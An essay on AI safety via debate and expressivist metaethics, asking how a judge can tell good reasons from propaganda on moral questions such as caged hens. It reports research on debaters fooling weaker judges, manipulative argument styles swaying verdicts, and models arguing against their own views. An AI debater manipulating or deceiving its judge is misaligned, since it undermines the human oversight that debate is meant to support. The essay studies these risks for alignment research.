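# Expressivism and the difference between good reasons and propaganda in AI moral debate

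## AI debate on moral questions and the expressivist view of moral judgment

AI debate is a method of training and supervising AI systems in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. Researchers devised it for questions that are too hard for the judge to answer alone, including some moral questions. Expressivism is a family of views in moral philosophy which hold that a person who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude against it, not describing a moral fact. In a moral debate, a debater earns its reward by changing the judge's attitude, and propaganda can do that as well as good argument can. If there is no moral fact for the verdict to match, it is unclear what makes winning by good argument better than winning by propaganda.

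### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe the procedure in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater towards statements that raise its chance of winning.

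Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge might not have thought of the passport problem or the expedited service, but could weigh each point once a debater had raised it.

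The rationale for debate is that people can often check an answer they could not have found. When the flaw in an answer is too subtle for them to notice, a second system can point it out. That criticism may itself be wrong, so the first system can reply, and so on. Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy from complexity theory. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, and whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. If H answers a question q unaided, it can settle only problems in the class P. If one debater can supply evidence x for H to check, H can settle problems where the answer is yes exactly when some x gives H(q, x) = 1. These problems form the class NP, which contains P. If an opponent can then reply with y, the first debater wins only if some x makes H output 1 for every possible reply: ∃x ∀y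 H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". With polynomially many turns, best play on both sides can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

They offer this only as an analogy. The theorem starts with a problem that has right answers, and H is then chosen to suit that problem. This matters for moral questions because a human judge already has sympathies and blind spots, and nobody chose them to suit the right answers.

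With human judges, the proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than exposing an opponent's lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent under attack, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues describe the claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. It remains central to the case for debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four claims on which an argument for an AI system's safety could rest, and one is that good performance in the debate game implies that the system is mostly honest.

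The 2018 proposal also discusses the worry that training a very capable system to be convincing looks a lot like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead. They rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and because two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies. They hoped that under pressure from an opponent, being convincing would come to mean finding subtle points rather than "misleading salesmanship".

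### Why a moral question has no answer key

Researchers can test the central claim when they know the answer and the judge does not. In the first experiment, the debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the few pixels that they revealed. Every image came with a label, so the experimenters could count how often the liar won. Later experiments are far more ambitious but still need known answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model by reinforcement learning to debate solutions to mathematics problems before a weaker judge, and found that the model learned to fool the judge more slowly with debate than without it. They chose mathematics because a program can compare the final answer with a reference answer. Yet the tasks that they think most need such methods include "navigating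 subjective value judgments and tradeoffs", where no reference answer exists.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe a dilemma. People want debate for questions on which they have no other source of truth, because if they had one, they could train on it directly. But without one, they cannot measure whether a debate reached the correct answer. Irving and Askell advise beginning with checkable questions and working up to value-laden ones. This is sensible, but it assumes that a judge who is good at spotting false claims about physics will also be good at spotting whatever goes wrong in a moral argument. Irving and colleagues had already said that one could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and doubt it for complex moral questions. They asked whether people will be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments". This phrasing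 assumes that a sentiment can be wrong, and an expressivist has to explain how it can be.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define a function τ that takes a question, an answer and a state of the world, and returns the answer's distance from the truth. A debate design is good to the extent that best play leads to answers with a low τ. For the question of which restaurant to visit, they suggest that τ could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. It is much less clear what τ should be when the question is whether some way of treating animals is wrong. One candidate is distance from what people really want. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes this whole line of research as assuming that a function encodes our true preferences, and that this function is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI. But even if we knew what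 people truly prefer, we could still ask whether they are right to prefer it.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving suggested two ways to test debate on normative questions. Experimenters could give judges pairs of résumés that differ only in whether the applicant's name sounds black or white. They don't need to know how good the applicant is, because they are confident that the name should make no difference. Or they could find two experts who agree on an answer and pay one of them to argue against it. Both tests seem worth running, but each relies on a moral judgment that people already share, so neither helps when that judgment is in dispute.

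Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, gave language models subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and first recorded which side each model took when asked repeatedly and in different words. They then counted a model as lying if it argued against its own recorded view. This definition of lying works for questions that have no answer key, but Carro and colleagues accept that they cannot compute the judge's accuracy on such questions. The definition also doesn't separate good reasons from propaganda, because a debater can defend a view it sincerely holds with propaganda or give excellent reasons for one it doesn't hold.

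LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further and argue that nobody can build a benchmark of morally correct answers. They blame the failure of earlier attempts partly on the assumption that ethics is objective. For debate, it is enough to make the weaker point that people don't agree on an answer key for contested questions. A philosopher who believes in moral facts can grant this and say that correct answers exist but nobody has a list of them. Expressivists are in a more awkward position, because they deny that a moral verdict describes anything an answer key could list.

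### What expressivists hold

Expressivists start by distinguishing beliefs, which are about how things are, from attitudes, which are states of being for or against something, such as wanting or disapproving of it. Philosophers often separate the two by their "direction of fit". If someone believes there are eggs in the cupboard and finds it empty, they have made a mistake and should give up the belief. But if they just want there to be eggs in the cupboard, finding it empty doesn't make the desire a mistake, and they can go and buy some.

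On a descriptive view of ethics, "Buying these eggs is wrong" works like "These eggs are brown". It states a belief, which is true if the act has the property of being wrong. By contrast, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* defines expressivism as the view that moral claims express states of mind other than belief, and that those states make up the meaning of the claims.

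Expressing an attitude is different from reporting that one has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* uses this difference to distinguish expressivism from a form of subjectivism on which "That is wrong" means roughly "I disapprove of that". On that subjectivist view, the speaker states a belief about herself, which is true as long as she disapproves. Two people who argue about whether caging hens is wrong therefore do not contradict each other, since each may be reporting their own attitude accurately. Expressivists say that the two disagree in attitude, meaning that no outcome could satisfy both of their attitudes. One wants to get rid of the cages and the other wants to keep them, and they may stay opposed even after they come to share every belief about hens.

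Expressivism is attractive partly because it doesn't have to find a place in the world for moral properties beyond those the sciences study, or explain how anyone detects them. It also fits the link between moral judgment and motivation. A person who sincerely concludes that buying the eggs is wrong usually feels some pull against buying them, as one would expect if the conclusion is an attitude, whereas a belief about a property might not motivate them at all. Expressivists also have a simple explanation of why moral differences require other differences. If buying from one farm is wrong and buying from another is not, the farms must differ in some other way. Someone who believes in separate moral properties has to explain why those properties never vary on their own. For an expressivist such as R. M. Hare, a person who condemns one farm and approves of another exactly like it is being inconsistent.

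The best-known objection to expressivism concerns moral words in sentences that express no approval or disapproval of their subject. A person with nothing against lying can say, "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong." The word "wrong" seems to mean the same there as in "Lying is wrong", but the speaker is not expressing disapproval of lying. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, and it matters for debate because so much moral argument uses conditionals of this kind. According to *Expressivism* (van Roojen, 2015), later expressivists have gone somewhat further than early ones in accounting for such complex sentences, and most of them hope to vindicate everyday moral practice rather than debunk it.

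Three expressivists have said the most that is relevant to good and bad ways of changing a moral attitude. C. L. Stevenson, who developed emotivism, the early form of expressivism, held that moral words express the speaker's approval or disapproval and tend to evoke the same in the hearer. Allan Gibbard holds that to call an act or a feeling rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism starts from attitudes and aims to explain why people may nonetheless speak of moral truth, knowledge and error.

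### A debate about caged hens

Expressivists can accept that people argue about ethics. *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014), for instance, develops an account of ethical argument that is compatible with expressivism. It is harder for them to explain what makes an argument good. In ordinary speech, a good reason is a consideration that ought to count for or against an attitude, whether or not it moves anyone. (Stevenson used "reason" more loosely, for any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to change someone's attitude.) Propaganda here means an attempt to change attitudes by means that do not depend on good reasons. Someone who believes in moral facts can say that good reasons are evidence of those facts and propaganda is not. Expressivists have more difficulty drawing the distinction, because they must also explain the "ought" in the definition of a good reason in terms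 of attitudes, and propagandists have attitudes too.

The reward in AI debate exposes the difficulty because it depends only on how the judge responds. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a fundamental tension that debaters' incentive to persuade the judge may pull them away from honesty. The tension exists on factual questions too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved human verdicts on detective stories, whichever suspect the arguments favoured. But each story had a culprit, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong.

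Suppose instead that the question is whether buying eggs from caged hens is wrong. Debater A argues that it is and debater B that it is not, and they make four moves between them.

1. A reports a finding on how much the hens suffer.
2. A warns the judge that friends whom the judge admires would despise a vote for B.
3. B shows that the judge accepts similar treatment of other animals.
4. B says that cruelty "in the true sense" means delight in suffering, so that farmers who take no delight in it are not cruel.

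Any of these moves might win the vote. Move 1 gives the judge something new to believe about hens, and Move 2 something new to believe about friends. Move 3 works on the judge's attitudes other than belief, and need not add any information about hens. Move 4 concerns the meaning of a word.

The claim that lies are hard to defend does little to help sort these moves. A debater could make the first three without saying anything false, since the hens may well suffer, the friends may well be scornful, and the judge may well eat pork from pigs kept in narrow stalls. Whether move 4 is false depends on who decides what "cruelty" means.

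Debate has a defence that one-sided persuasion lacks, because the opponent can answer back. B can tell the judge that the friends' contempt has nothing to do with hens, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to penalise misleading behaviour once the other side has exposed it. This works if the judge already thinks the contempt of friends should not count. But a judge who treats admired people's opinions as a fair guide to right and wrong may vote for A despite B's complaint. The complaint is also another statement aimed at the judge's attitudes, and B would have the same incentive to make it if A had offered only move 1.

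## Stevenson's emotivism and the charge that it cannot tell argument from propaganda

The emotivist Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) would have agreed that B's complaint about the friends is another attempt to change the judge's attitude, because he thought both sides in any moral argument are trying to change attitudes. Critics have concluded that he cannot tell argument from propaganda. But he did distinguish between ways of changing attitudes, and he had an answer to them.

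### Why agreement on the facts may not end a dispute

In his essay collection *Facts and Values*, Stevenson (1963) describes a dispute about wages. A union representative says that a company's workers ought to be paid more, and the company's representative replies that they ought not to be. The two may disagree about facts, such as how much the cost of living has risen or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. They also disagree in attitude, because the union favours a rise, the company opposes it, and each wants to change the other's attitude.

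Stevenson argues that the disagreement in attitude predominates. The union will stop pressing its figures on living costs once the company supports higher wages, even if the company still doubts them. But if the two sides agree on every figure and the company still opposes the rise, neither will think the dispute is over. Their attitudes also determine which facts are worth raising. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will answer that this is true but irrelevant. Stevenson explains that information about wages in such different circumstances is unlikely to change either side's attitude to wages now.

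Stevenson argued that people might agree on all the facts and still differ in attitude, though learning more facts often does bring attitudes together. He imagined two people arguing about whether a public dole would be good, one sympathetic by nature and the other cold. They could discover every consequence of the dole and still disagree. He didn't claim to know how common such cases are. He thought it useful to assume that shared knowledge will lead to shared values, because people who assume this will look for their factual disagreements, but he saw no good evidence that it is true.

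His theory also avoids a problem that some of its rivals face. Suppose "good" meant "approved by most people", a definition Stevenson attributes, with some simplification, to David Hume. Then anyone could prove a moral claim by taking a vote. A munitions maker who declares that war is good would have to back down on learning that most people disapprove of it. Stevenson expects the munitions maker to insist more strongly instead, since there would be more minds to change.

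The American philosopher Brand Blanshard, a determined critic of emotivism, grants part of the case for it in the Gifford Lectures' *Emotivism*. Nobody would try to change a chemist's view of what sugar is made of by working on the chemist's emotions, but moral opinions do shift with feeling. Even a judge's masterly summing-up is unlikely to convince a criminal's mother that her son deserves the gallows. Blanshard thinks this makes the intellectual independence of moral judgments suspect, though he doesn't think it proves that they are merely feelings.

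### How moral words change attitudes

Stevenson held that part of a moral word's meaning is its power to influence attitudes. He recognized an obvious difficulty, that a word's psychological effects vary a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains this with his own examples. "Connecticut" may bring back memories for an old resident, while a postmaster who sorts mail all day reacts with a toss of the hand. If meaning changed with every such reaction, it would not help explain how people understand one another.

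His solution was to treat meaning as a disposition, a standing tendency to produce certain effects in certain circumstances. Coffee has the power to stimulate, even though the effect of a particular cup depends on how tired the drinker is and the state of their stomach. Similarly, a word acquires, through its history of use, a fairly stable tendency to express certain states of mind in speakers and evoke them in hearers. Its descriptive meaning is its tendency to express and evoke beliefs and other thoughts, and its emotive meaning is its tendency to express and evoke attitudes and feelings. "Courageous" has both kinds of meaning, since it conveys that someone acted in spite of fear and also tends to express admiration and evoke it in others.

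A word's meaning differs from the purpose someone uses it for. A man who tells a visiting neighbour "I am loaded down with work" may be giving news, dropping a hint or asking for sympathy, but the words mean the same each time. So a speaker can use a moral word for a bad purpose without there being any fault in the word's meaning. The munitions maker who calls war good and the unselfish person who calls peace the supreme good are both using "good" to persuade. Stevenson says explicitly that he isn't describing "the good way of using 'good'", and adds that he would be willing, at another time, to join in condemning the munitions maker.

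Stevenson offered several rough translations of "This is good", the best known being "I approve of this; do so as well." The first half describes the speaker's attitude, and the second represents the tendency of "good" to spread that attitude. He criticized this model himself. He thought a command was too blunt, because moral claims guide people more than they order them, and nobody can come to approve of something just by trying. He also thought it wrongly suggested that the speaker only wants to make converts, when many speakers are ready to reconsider.

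The first half of the model has problems too. Suppose Smith says complimenting people is good because he believes it builds self-esteem, and Jones says it is bad because he believes it breeds excessive pride. The model treats their remarks as reports that Smith approves and Jones disapproves, which leaves out their disagreement about what compliments do to people. It also implies that debater A could not fully justify the claim that buying the eggs is wrong without giving evidence that A disapproves of buying them. Such evidence would be odd to ask for and would not help the judge.

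Stevenson therefore offered another pattern of analysis, in which "This is good" means that the thing has certain qualities X, Y and Z, while the word "good" also carries its emotive meaning. This gives facts a larger role. If a judge uses "cruel" to mean "causing needless pain", the judge can investigate whether caging hens is cruel. But people can disagree about which qualities to put in place of X, Y and Z, and Stevenson thought that choosing them often means taking sides on a moral question.

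### Rational and nonrational methods

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson defines a reason loosely, as "any statement about any matter of fact" that a speaker "considers likely to alter attitudes". The statement can be false, and he says it may be called a reason, "though not necessarily a 'valid' one", whether or not the hearer accepts it.

Some reasons are logically connected with the judgment they attack. If part of what Smith means by calling a policy good is that it doesn't burden the poor, evidence that it does burden them contradicts Smith's judgment. More often the connection is psychological. Someone who has never thought about the policy may come to disapprove of it after learning that it burdens the poor and makes little difference to the rich, even though this contradicts nothing they believed before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson also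 counted appeals to authority and facts about how someone came to hold a belief or attitude as reasons.

Stevenson called a method of moral argument rational if it gives reasons that change attitudes by changing beliefs. Nonrational methods change attitudes in other ways, and he called those that use language "persuasion". Persuasion can use metaphor, rhythm, a pleading tone of voice and the emotional force of words. If everyone already knows that a woman acted in the face of fear, calling her courageous gives them no information but still invites them to admire her. If a man says that an act was right and, when asked why, replies only that it was a duty, he has repeated his praise without giving a reason.

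Stevenson did not intend his distinction between rational and persuasive methods to separate good argument from propaganda. In his dole example, the sympathetic person describes the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold one comes to see life differently. This is persuasion in his sense, and he says there is no reason to scorn it, since people's personalities grow only through this kind of contact with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of persuasion is Martin Luther King repeating "I have a dream". But a speaker who stirs up hatred of a minority by listing carefully chosen facts is using a rational method, as Stevenson defines it.

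Stevenson did insist that people should notice which method a speaker is using. He says that to point out persuasion is not necessarily to condemn it, then adds, "It is imperative, however, to distinguish between persuasion and rational demonstration."

### The struggle over the word "culture"

People are especially likely to miss persuasion when it takes the form of a definition. Stevenson's main example is an imaginary community in which "cultured" at first just meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People came to admire these qualities, and "culture" became a term of praise. They began to use it as a compliment for people who had only some of the qualities, so its descriptive meaning grew vague. Then someone who cared little for reading as such, but a great deal for imaginative sensitivity, announced that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity.

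Nobody had used "culture" in exactly that sense before. The praise attached to the word was so firmly established that it would survive a change in what the word described, and the speaker was trying to move that praise from one set of qualities to another, rather than report usage or introduce a convenient abbreviation. Stevenson calls this a persuasive definition. It gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while leaving its emotive meaning more or less unchanged, in a conscious or unconscious attempt to redirect people's attitudes. Such definitions often use the words "true" and "real". In Aldous Huxley's novel *Eyeless in Gaza*, which Stevenson quotes, a character jokes that the brewers' trade papers praise "true temperance", by which they mean wine at every meal and several large whiskies at the end of the evening.

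Persuasive definitions can also be informative. Some nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet". They used "poet" narrowly to deny Pope an honour, but they may also have been pointing out something that most poetry has and Pope's lacks. Stevenson says that readers need to know Pope's works and their own minds to decide whether to accept the critics' definition. He takes a similar view of the philosophers who dismissed metaphysics as "meaningless". They had pointed out real differences between metaphysics and science, but he suspects that they relied partly on the insulting word where they should have given an argument.

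Stevenson sometimes calls this sort of thing propaganda, and he doesn't always mean it as a criticism. He describes Plato's definition of justice, on which each class in the state does its own work, as "a beautiful and inspired kind of aristocratic propaganda". Here he means an attempt to win people over to a cause, and he leaves open whether there are also good reasons to join it.

### Brandt's objection

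In 1950 Richard Brandt, later Stevenson's colleague at the University of Michigan, put the problem of propaganda in its clearest form. His example was a man who comes to disapprove of socialized medicine because he thinks that any expression of approval would get him thrown out of his favourite club. Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

1. If a moral judgment expresses an attitude, no fact can prove it. A fact can support the judgment only by causing someone to take up the attitude.
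2. So a fact is relevant to the judgment if it is likely to have that effect, and there is nothing more to relevance than this.
3. The thought of losing his club can cause the man to disapprove of socialized medicine.
4. So that thought is as relevant as anything else he might have considered, including what happens to patients.

But that isn't how people think about ethics. They hold, as Brandt puts it, that "some persuasive beliefs are distinctly irrelevant".

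Stevenson replied in the same year and rejected the second step. He said that calling a reason relevant sometimes means saying that it ought to make a difference to the judgment. Most people will agree that the threat to the man's membership is irrelevant in this sense, because they feel that it ought not to influence him. They are then making a normative judgment about how the man reached his own. Stevenson thought it important to make such judgments, but his task was "not to judge but only to understand what goes on in ethics".

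The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Brandt's objection as a misunderstanding, which seems a little unfair to Brandt. In his essay on the wage dispute, published two years earlier, Stevenson wrote that the wages of fifty years ago are irrelevant simply because they are unlikely to affect anyone's attitude, and that a relevant belief must be likely to do so. This is the second step of Brandt's argument almost word for word. It is also a poor description of the dispute, which the reply to Brandt fits better. A union representative who calls the old wages irrelevant isn't predicting how people will react. If the comparison began to sway some of the workers, the representative would insist even more strongly that it was irrelevant.

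### What the reply saves

With this reply, Stevenson can deny that a good reason is the same thing as an effective one. Allan (2015), in *A Defence of Emotivism*, uses it against H. J. McCloskey, who accused Stevenson of equating the two. Allan explains that when Stevenson says a fact "supports" a judgment, he means only that the fact moves the hearer. It is a separate question whether the fact is a good reason, and answering it takes a normative judgment. If "good reason" just meant "effective reason", a survey could establish which reasons are good. Stevenson had rejected Hume's definition of "good" for much the same fault.

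He said something similar about validity, the subject of a whole chapter of *Ethics and Language*. Allan reports that Stevenson reserved "valid" for its usual role in logic and science, where he thought it was not a normative term. A debater who contradicts herself, or generalises from two farms to all farms, has made a mistake whatever anyone's attitudes are. When a choice between methods does not depend on validity in that sense, to recommend one is "to moralize about the ways of moralists". Stevenson denied that it follows that "One method is as good as another, so long as it impresses people." That conclusion would be a value judgment about methods, and his theory gives it no support.

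So an emotivist can condemn propaganda as strongly as anyone else. She can sincerely say that nobody should vote on the treatment of hens out of fear of what friends will think, but she can't claim that her theory of moral language proves it.

Blanshard wrote in 1949 that general acceptance of strong emotivism would be "an international disaster". Stevenson had already conceded in *Ethics and Language* that his analysis gives no assurance that dictators and self-seeking politicians will fail "if left unopposed". He advised opposing them with both clear-minded reasons and the words "right" and "wrong", which otherwise only they would use. AI debate does provide an opponent, but Irving and colleagues also hoped that the honest side would have an advantage. Nothing in Stevenson's theory gives an advantage to the debater with the better moral view.

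### What the reply leaves unexplained

Stevenson says that calling a reason irrelevant is a normative judgment, but he says very little about what that judgment means. If we apply his own model, "The threat to your membership is irrelevant" would mean roughly "I disapprove of letting that threat affect one's view of socialized medicine; do so as well." One strength of this analysis is that the disapproval is directed at how the man reached his view, so someone who also opposes socialized medicine can still object to his reason.

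But people disapprove of one another's reasoning on all sorts of grounds. The man's wife might want him to stop worrying about the club because it makes him dull company, or because it will lead him to vote against her party. Neither objection is that the threat has no bearing on whether socialized medicine is a good idea. Calling a reason irrelevant criticises it in one specific way, and Stevenson doesn't say which attitude that criticism expresses.

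It is also not clear that the criticism is a moral one. A tired juror who falls for a pleasant voice has reasoned badly, but few people would call the juror wicked. A parent who invents a monster to keep a small child away from a pond has perhaps done nothing wrong, though the monster is no reason to stay away. Giving a good reason and behaving well towards the hearer therefore seem to be different things. Stevenson treats judgments about both as evaluations of a method. Allan quotes him as saying that an inquiry into which facts justify a moral conclusion "does not stand apart from an evaluative inquiry but simply continues it". Even if that is true, it doesn't help us tell the two kinds of evaluation apart.

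The club member may sincerely think that his fellow members are sensible people whose displeasure is a good sign that a policy is misguided. He and Brandt then disagree in attitude about what should count as a reason. They can try to settle this as before, by stating facts that might move the other person or by persuasion. McCloskey complained that on this view it is "entirely up to us" what counts as a good reason, even when the reason is as plain as consistency. Suppose someone judges B good but refuses to judge A good, although the two are identical. McCloskey thinks this is as absurd as seeing no reason to stay out of the road when a truck is speeding towards you. Allan answers that Stevenson exempts logic, so Stevenson too can call that person absurd. This seems right, but the club member has not contradicted himself, so Brandt cannot use logic against him.

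None of this shows that emotivism is false. Stevenson's task was descriptive, and he was entitled to stop where he did. (In 1968 he did address a related problem, how people who express attitudes can admit that they may be wrong.) But people deciding how to reward an AI debater need what he left out, a way to tell good reasons from propaganda.

### Hare on telling and getting

R. M. Hare agreed with the emotivists that moral judgments are not descriptions, but he thought "their irrationalism" was mistaken, in a remark quoted by the New World Encyclopedia. He complained that Stevenson had confused telling someone to do something with getting them to do it. For example, a woman who knows that her brother always does the opposite of what she asks might tell him to keep the window closed in order to get him to open it.

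Logic applies to telling someone to do something, but not to getting them to do it, where any method that works will do. "Close that window and open that same window" is an inconsistent instruction, even if it somehow produces the result the speaker wants. Hare worried that if a theory explains moral language by its effects on people, it will have no room for the logic of moral argument, and propaganda will be as much a part of moral discussion as anything else.

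Stevenson's defenders reply that he never explained meaning by a speaker's aim on a given occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to his theory of dispositions, on which "closed" keeps its meaning even when the sister hopes for an open window. Stevenson himself had warned in 1937 against defining meaning so that it varies with the purposes for which people use words. He also moved some way towards his critics. In 1944 he wrote that moral words tend to "evoke" attitudes, but later, prompted by the philosopher J. O. Urmson, he preferred to say that they invite attitudes, which they can do even if the listener does not adopt them.

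This is a fair defence on the question of meaning, although a disposition to evoke attitudes is still partly a matter of effects. Who is right doesn't much matter for the debate about hens. Hare's distinction would help a judge catch a debater whose moral claims contradict one another. But debater A tells the judge that the hens suffer and that the judge's friends would despise a vote for B. Both statements may be true, and they are consistent, so the distinction wouldn't help the judge here.

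### MacIntyre on manipulation

In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre made the broader charge that emotivism erases the difference between manipulative and non-manipulative relations between people. His argument is roughly that someone who respects you offers what they take to be good reasons and leaves you to decide, while a manipulator uses whatever will work on you. If all moral talk is an effort to bring other people's attitudes into line with one's own, then the respectful person is doing the same thing as the manipulator.

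Mahon's *MacIntyre and the Emotivists* retells a story that MacIntyre takes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes belonged to a circle of admirers of the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that goodness is a real property that people detect by intuition. When members disagreed about what was good, they thought they were examining this property. In practice, Keynes recalled, the winners were those with "the greatest appearance of clear, undoubting conviction". Moore would gasp in disbelief and shake his head, Lytton Strachey would fall grimly silent, and Lowes Dickinson would shrug. MacIntyre concludes that there was no such property, and that they were expressing their own preferences while claiming an objectivity those preferences lacked.

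The story shows how a debate can go wrong, but it doesn't obviously count against Stevenson. These men believed in moral facts and still won arguments by gasping. Stevenson's theory at least provides a name for this, since a gasp changes attitudes without giving a reason.

Mahon quotes a complaint that MacIntyre's interpretations of Stevenson are "plainly travesties", though he defends MacIntyre against it. Stevenson's writing gives the complaint some support. He said that a disagreement in attitude need not be an occasion for "forensic rivalry" and may be an exchange in which the two sides influence each other and both benefit. When two friends argue about where to have dinner, he expects both to be willing to change their minds. He later regretted having said so much about conflict between people and so little about a single person's uncertainty, because it made people seem less ready to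 revise their moral views than they are. His reply to Brandt also applies here, since calling a relation manipulative is a normative judgment, and emotivists can make such judgments and act on them.

So the charge that emotivism erases the difference between reasoning and manipulation is too strong. It would be fairer to say that, for an emotivist, a person has to take a moral stand to distinguish them. Stevenson's milder picture depends on people who are open to influence themselves. This should worry supporters of AI debate, because the two debaters in Irving and colleagues' game are rewarded for changing the judge's mind and gain nothing by changing their own.

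### The four moves in Stevenson's terms

Move 4 in the debate about caged hens is a persuasive definition. B says that cruelty "in the true sense" means delight in suffering. The word still condemns, but B is trying to stop it from applying to farmers who are merely indifferent. Stevenson would class this as nonrational. He would probably add that enjoying an animal's pain really does differ from not caring about it, and that B may have helped the judge by mentioning the difference. The judge still has to decide whether indifference deserves the same condemnation, and the definition of "cruelty" can't settle that.

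In move 3, B points out that the judge accepts similar treatment of other animals. This is a fact about the judge that B expects to change the judge's attitude, so it is a reason. It has logical force only if the judge has already accepted some principle that covers both cases, such as that close confinement is never wrong in itself. Otherwise the judge can condemn the cages and accept the pig stalls without contradiction. The judge may still feel uncomfortable about the combination, but could get rid of the discomfort by turning against the stalls, which would not help B.

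Move 1, the finding about how much the hens suffer, is the clearest case of a rational method. A tries to change the judge's attitude by giving the judge a new belief about hens.

Move 2 does the same with a belief about friends. A makes a factual claim, that the judge's friends would despise a vote for B, because it is likely to alter the judge's attitude. By the 1944 definition the claim is a reason, and a debater who uses it is using a rational method. Stevenson describes almost exactly this move in his 1937 essay. He says that a person who wants to convince someone that stealing is wrong will point out the consequences of theft, and will also vividly describe how others will disapprove of the thief, if that seems likely to work. He treats both as means of influence.

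One might object that the warning about the friends changes the judge's vote but not the judge's attitude. McCloskey similarly asked whether Stevenson would have to count threats and torture as moral reasons if they took the form of statements. Allan's general answer is that, for Stevenson, something counts as an ethical reason only insofar as it redirects a moral attitude, by which Allan means one of a person's deepest and most reflective ideals, or an attitude that answers to them. This would exclude the warning if the judge privately thinks the cages are fine and votes for A to keep the peace, but not if the judge wants to be the kind of person those friends admire and really does come to disapprove of the cages, although A collects the same reward in both cases.

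Stevenson could still say that the friends' contempt is irrelevant, but that would be his own moral view, and his division of methods would not support it. A judge who followed that division and ignored everything nonrational would have to disregard the most moving description of a hen's life that A could give, but could still worry about the friends' contempt.

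## Gibbard: a good reason is one that the norms we accept tell us to weigh

Stevenson thought calling a reason irrelevant was a normative judgment, but he never said which attitude it expresses. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard offered an answer in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). On his view, people accept norms about how much weight to give considerations when they decide what to do or how to feel. Calling a consideration a good reason expresses acceptance of norms that give it weight, and calling it irrelevant expresses acceptance of norms that give it none.

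This is part of norm-expressivism, Gibbard's general theory that to call something rational, in the sense that it "makes sense", is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. Moral judgments are a special case. Gibbard holds that, excuses aside, an act is wrong if it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. So someone who concludes that buying eggs from caged hens is wrong accepts norms that permit the buyer to feel guilty and others to be angry.

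### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

Gibbard starts with conversation to explain what it is to accept a norm. People discuss situations that are not in front of them, such as an old quarrel or a future famine, and work out together what to do, think or feel in them. These discussions affect how they later behave. If friends conclude that people ought to give to famine relief, and this moves them to give when the next famine comes, norms are governing what they do. Someone who accepts a norm is also disposed to avow it, or speak up for it, when people talk without censoring themselves and demand consistency from one another. *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* (Sinnott-Armstrong 1993) quotes Gibbard's definition of accepting a norm as "whatever psychic state, if any, gives rise to" this kind of avowal and governance.

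A norm can also control people who don't think it should. Gibbard's example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Many volunteers, though visibly distressed, kept going. Gibbard says that such a volunteer "thinks that it makes no sense to cooperate", because the norms he accepts as weightiest in the situation forbid it. He cooperates anyway because he is in the grip of a norm of doing what the experimenter asks.

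This gives expressivists a way to describe one kind of manipulation. Suppose a debater is so courteous that the judge would feel rude voting for the other side. If the judge would say, on calm reflection, that manners have nothing to do with how hens should be treated, then the debater has won by using a norm that grips the judge, without changing the norms the judge accepts about animals.

### A reason for what?

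In *Attitude, Affect, and Authority*, Kalderon explains how Gibbard extends this to reasons. To treat something as a reason is to accept a norm that prescribes weighing it in favour of something. So a person who says "R is a reason to do X" expresses acceptance of a norm that prescribes weighing R in favour of X.

Judging that a reason is good is therefore different from being moved by it. The thought of losing his club may move Brandt's club member to disapprove of socialized medicine, even though he accepts norms that give that thought no weight and is ashamed of its influence on him. Conversely, Sinnott-Armstrong points out that he can believe he has some reason to go skydiving but feel no urge to go, if he thinks other reasons outweigh it.

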